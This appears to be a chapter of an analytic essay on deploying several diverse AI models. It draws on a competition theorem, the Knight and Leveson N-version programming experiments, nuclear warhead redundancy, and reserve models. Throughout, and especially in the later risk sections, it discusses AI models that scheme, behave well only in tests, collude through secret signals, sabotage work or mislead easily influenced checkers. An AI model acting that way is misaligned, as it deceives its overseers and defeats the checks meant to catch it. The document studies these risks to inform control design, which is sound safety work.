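A theorem from economics seems to show that choosing a single AI can work well even if none of the candidates has good aims. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who can consult several medical AIs, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each AI aims to improve the patient's health but also favours its sponsor's drugs. Every drug has one sponsor, so if all the companies take part, each drug gets the same bonus in the average of the AIs' aims. The favouritism then cancels out, leaving only the aim of improving the patient's health.

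More generally, the theorem requires the user's interests to lie within the span of the providers' aims:

weighted average of the providers' aims + a constant = the user's interests, to within ε

The weights can't be negative, and the error must be no more than ε for every action the user could take and every state of the world. (This ε is unrelated to Nardo's.) The providers then settle into an equilibrium, in which none can do better by changing its AI while the others keep theirs. Collina and colleagues prove that the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned AI. If the user's benefit runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1.

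In one version, which closely resembles down-selection, the user evaluates all the AIs and then picks one. The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that the user does worse than the theorem's guarantee. Any provider could then offer the AI that is best for the user, and the user would choose it. In equilibrium no provider wants to do this, so none of them prefers the outcome that is best for the user to the current one. That outcome therefore can't score higher on the weighted average of their aims either. This average is almost the same as the user's own interests, so the user can't be doing much worse than with a perfectly aligned AI, which contradicts the assumption.

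The proof depends on the user knowing how much benefit to expect from each AI. A selector with a blind spot has only the scores, so competition would give providers a reason to raise those scores whether or not the AIs became better for the user. The theorem also assumes that the user can learn how each AI will behave before choosing it, which would not be true of a model that behaves well only in tests.

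The condition about the span of aims can fail too, so having more providers helps only if their faults differ. If all four candidates aim to hide their own mistakes, any weighted average of their aims would also favour hiding mistakes, and the theorem would give no guarantee to a user who wants honesty.

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of models could be more accurate than any one of them. They used 100 variations of a prompt, each of which gave a language model slightly different preferences. The best weighted combination had about 52% less error than the best single variation on moral judgements, and more than 70% less on film ratings. However, a simple average did worse than the best single variation on film ratings. The researchers found good weights by fitting them to known answers, which a project looking for hidden aims doesn't have.

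The guarantee also weakens when one AI must serve many different users. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the guarantee can extend to every user if providers tailor their AIs to each one. If each provider must offer the same AI to everyone, there can be an equilibrium in which the AIs give users no useful information. A provider might withhold information from everyone because it dislikes what some users would do with it. A project that gives every ministry the same model is closer to the case without tailoring. A stronger condition on the providers' aims, with some further assumptions, restores the guarantee.

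Some experimental evidence suggests the opposite. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes simulations of sales, elections and social media in which researchers trained language models to win over an audience. As the models got better at this, they misbehaved more. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the audiences rewarded what appealed to them, which may have differed from what was good for them. The same problem arises when a selector rewards the wrong qualities.

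### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers tried something like mixed deployment decades ago. In *N-version programming*, several teams write separate programs to the same specification. The programs run together, and if their answers differ, the system uses the majority answer. Engineers hoped the teams would make different mistakes, so that two programs would rarely fail on the same input.

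Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Every program then had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. A common set would have removed the same faults from all the programs and made them look more independent than they were. A selector who gives every model the same tests also screens out the same faults from all of them, so the faults that the finalists share will be ones that the tests miss.

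Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million simulated cases. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two of the 1,255 cases, eight programs failed at once.

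The specification did not cause the shared mistakes, some of which came from misunderstandings of geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. All the shared faults that the researchers found in their first analysis involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the same mistakes as others.

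Voting still made failures about 17 times rarer. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have made failures roughly 600 times rarer.

The reply answered Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students. They had argued that the experiment was a small class project with poor development standards. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, described a stricter process, with rules to keep teams apart and requirements to make their programs differ. In one experiment that followed such a process, six programs in six languages had 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical.

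Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can still make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't show whether failures are independent. They also pointed out that the specification for the six programs was 64 pages long and dictated many of the algorithms, which left less room for variety. A separate NASA study of 20 programs, which one of the critics had worked on, also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson had the better evidence on independence, but how much diversity can achieve remained an open question. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults debatable in a later study, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

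The programs also had an advantage over AI models, because each case had a correct answer that the researchers could check. Some real systems avoided the need for a majority by using a safe default. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and if their results differed, the lights turned red. An AI project could similarly hold back a software change when two models disagree about whether it is safe. A safe default would be much harder to find for a model that gives advice during a crisis.

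### Two warheads for each missile

The United States keeps at least two types of nuclear warhead for each of its main long-range missiles. Its land-based Minuteman III missiles can carry the W78 or the W87, and its submarine-launched Trident II missiles can carry the W76 or the W88. If engineers found a serious defect in one type, the military could load more of the other.

The Navy faced this danger in the mid-1960s, when officials found that a defective safety mechanism might have disabled a large share of one version of the W47, a warhead for its early Polaris missiles.

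The land-based pair is more diverse than the Trident pair. Rival laboratories designed the two land-based warheads, Los Alamos the W78 and Livermore the W87, while Los Alamos designed both Trident warheads. But the government plans to replace the W78 with the W87-1, which is based on the W87, so the land-based warheads will become more alike. Even a programme with a strong reason to keep different designs can find it cheaper to build on one it already knows.

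The comparison with AI is limited, because officials worry mainly that a warhead will fail when they need it, and a defective warhead can't stop the others from working. A scheming AI model could be dangerous because it works well, so adding a second type of model could create a new danger as well as a backup.

### The dangers of adding models

Each extra model raises the chance that at least one is dangerous. The next table extends the earlier example to four models that share the work equally, each with an independent 30% chance of scheming.

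| Models in use | At least one schemes | All scheme | Risk if η = 2 | Risk if η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% | 19.5% | 38.7% |
| 4 | 76% | 0.8% | 14.3% | 46.6% |

If a single scheming model were enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk with four models would be 76%. This objection is strongest for tasks where one leak or act of sabotage can't be undone, and weaker when the extra model only checks another's work. A down-selection has already produced all four models, so the extra danger comes from giving the losing models access to real systems. Storing them instead would mostly leave a risk of theft.

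Another objection is that several scheming models might collude against the project, especially if they are much more capable than the people in charge and would all gain by it. The calculations above already allow for this, because they treat two scheming models as just as dangerous as two copies of one. Nardo thinks this assumption is too pessimistic, since models with different aims might expose each other's plans and would find it harder to agree on secret signals. A project could also make collusion harder by limiting which models can communicate and by picking each task's checker at random.

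A scheming model could also try to win over an honest one, which the calculations leave out. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave AI systems different values and tried to push them towards extreme positions. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions, but for the same reason they might be harder to correct if they had already gone wrong. Open models were easier to influence and gave a wider range of views, which the researchers see as a strength because the models can correct one another. But a scheming worker could more easily mislead a checker that is easy to influence, so a project would want checkers that resist influence.

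Splitting the testing budget between models could cancel the benefit of keeping several, because each would get less scrutiny. Suppose that spending the whole budget on one model leaves a 30% chance that it is scheming. With η = 2, two independent models that share the budget are still safer if each one's chance of scheming stays below about 42%. If scheming in the two models has a correlation of 0.8, the limit falls to about 32%, so even slightly worse testing could make the pair less safe than the single model. Knight and Leveson raised a similar question about software, and knew of only one university experiment that had compared N-version programming with alternatives such as better testing.

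Cost used to be one of the main objections to N-version programming, because writing *N* programs cost about *N* times as much as writing one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are trying the method again. Running every task on four AI models would still use about four times the computing power. Having a second model check only the most dangerous 5% of the work would add about 5% to the computing power used, if checking a task takes as much as doing it. This extra computing would cost little compared with training a frontier model, although the project would also have to pay staff to maintain and test the second model.

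### Models in reserve

A reserve model stays switched off until the project needs it. It can't sabotage anything while it is off, so it avoids most of the danger of adding another model. But it also can't expose the selected model if that model is scheming. It helps only after someone has noticed a problem, so it is more useful against obvious faults than against hidden aims.

The easiest reserve to keep is the latest safe-looking version of the winning model, because it already fits the project's software. But it is also likely to share the winner's flaws. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, for example, the earlier version was still sycophantic. Suppose the winner and the reserve each have a 30% chance of a serious flaw, with a correlation of 0.8. If the project finds the flaw in the winner, the chance that the reserve has it too rises to 86%. An unrelated reserve with a 40% chance of a flaw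 would still be at 40%, so it would be a much better replacement even though it looked worse at first.

Nardo gives a similar rule for models that people try one at a time. If one fails, the next should be the one most likely to succeed given that failure, so models closely related to the failed one should be tried later. A project could keep two backup models for different emergencies. If an update introduced an obvious new fault, the project could return to the previous version within hours. If it distrusted the selected model's aims, it would need a model from another team, trained differently and chosen by a different standard.

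That second reserve will be less convenient and may be less capable. It will fall behind unless somebody keeps it working with new software and tests it against new threats. The project could keep it in working order by using it to check the winner's most sensitive work. Staff would then already know how to run it and could practise giving it the winner's tasks for a day.
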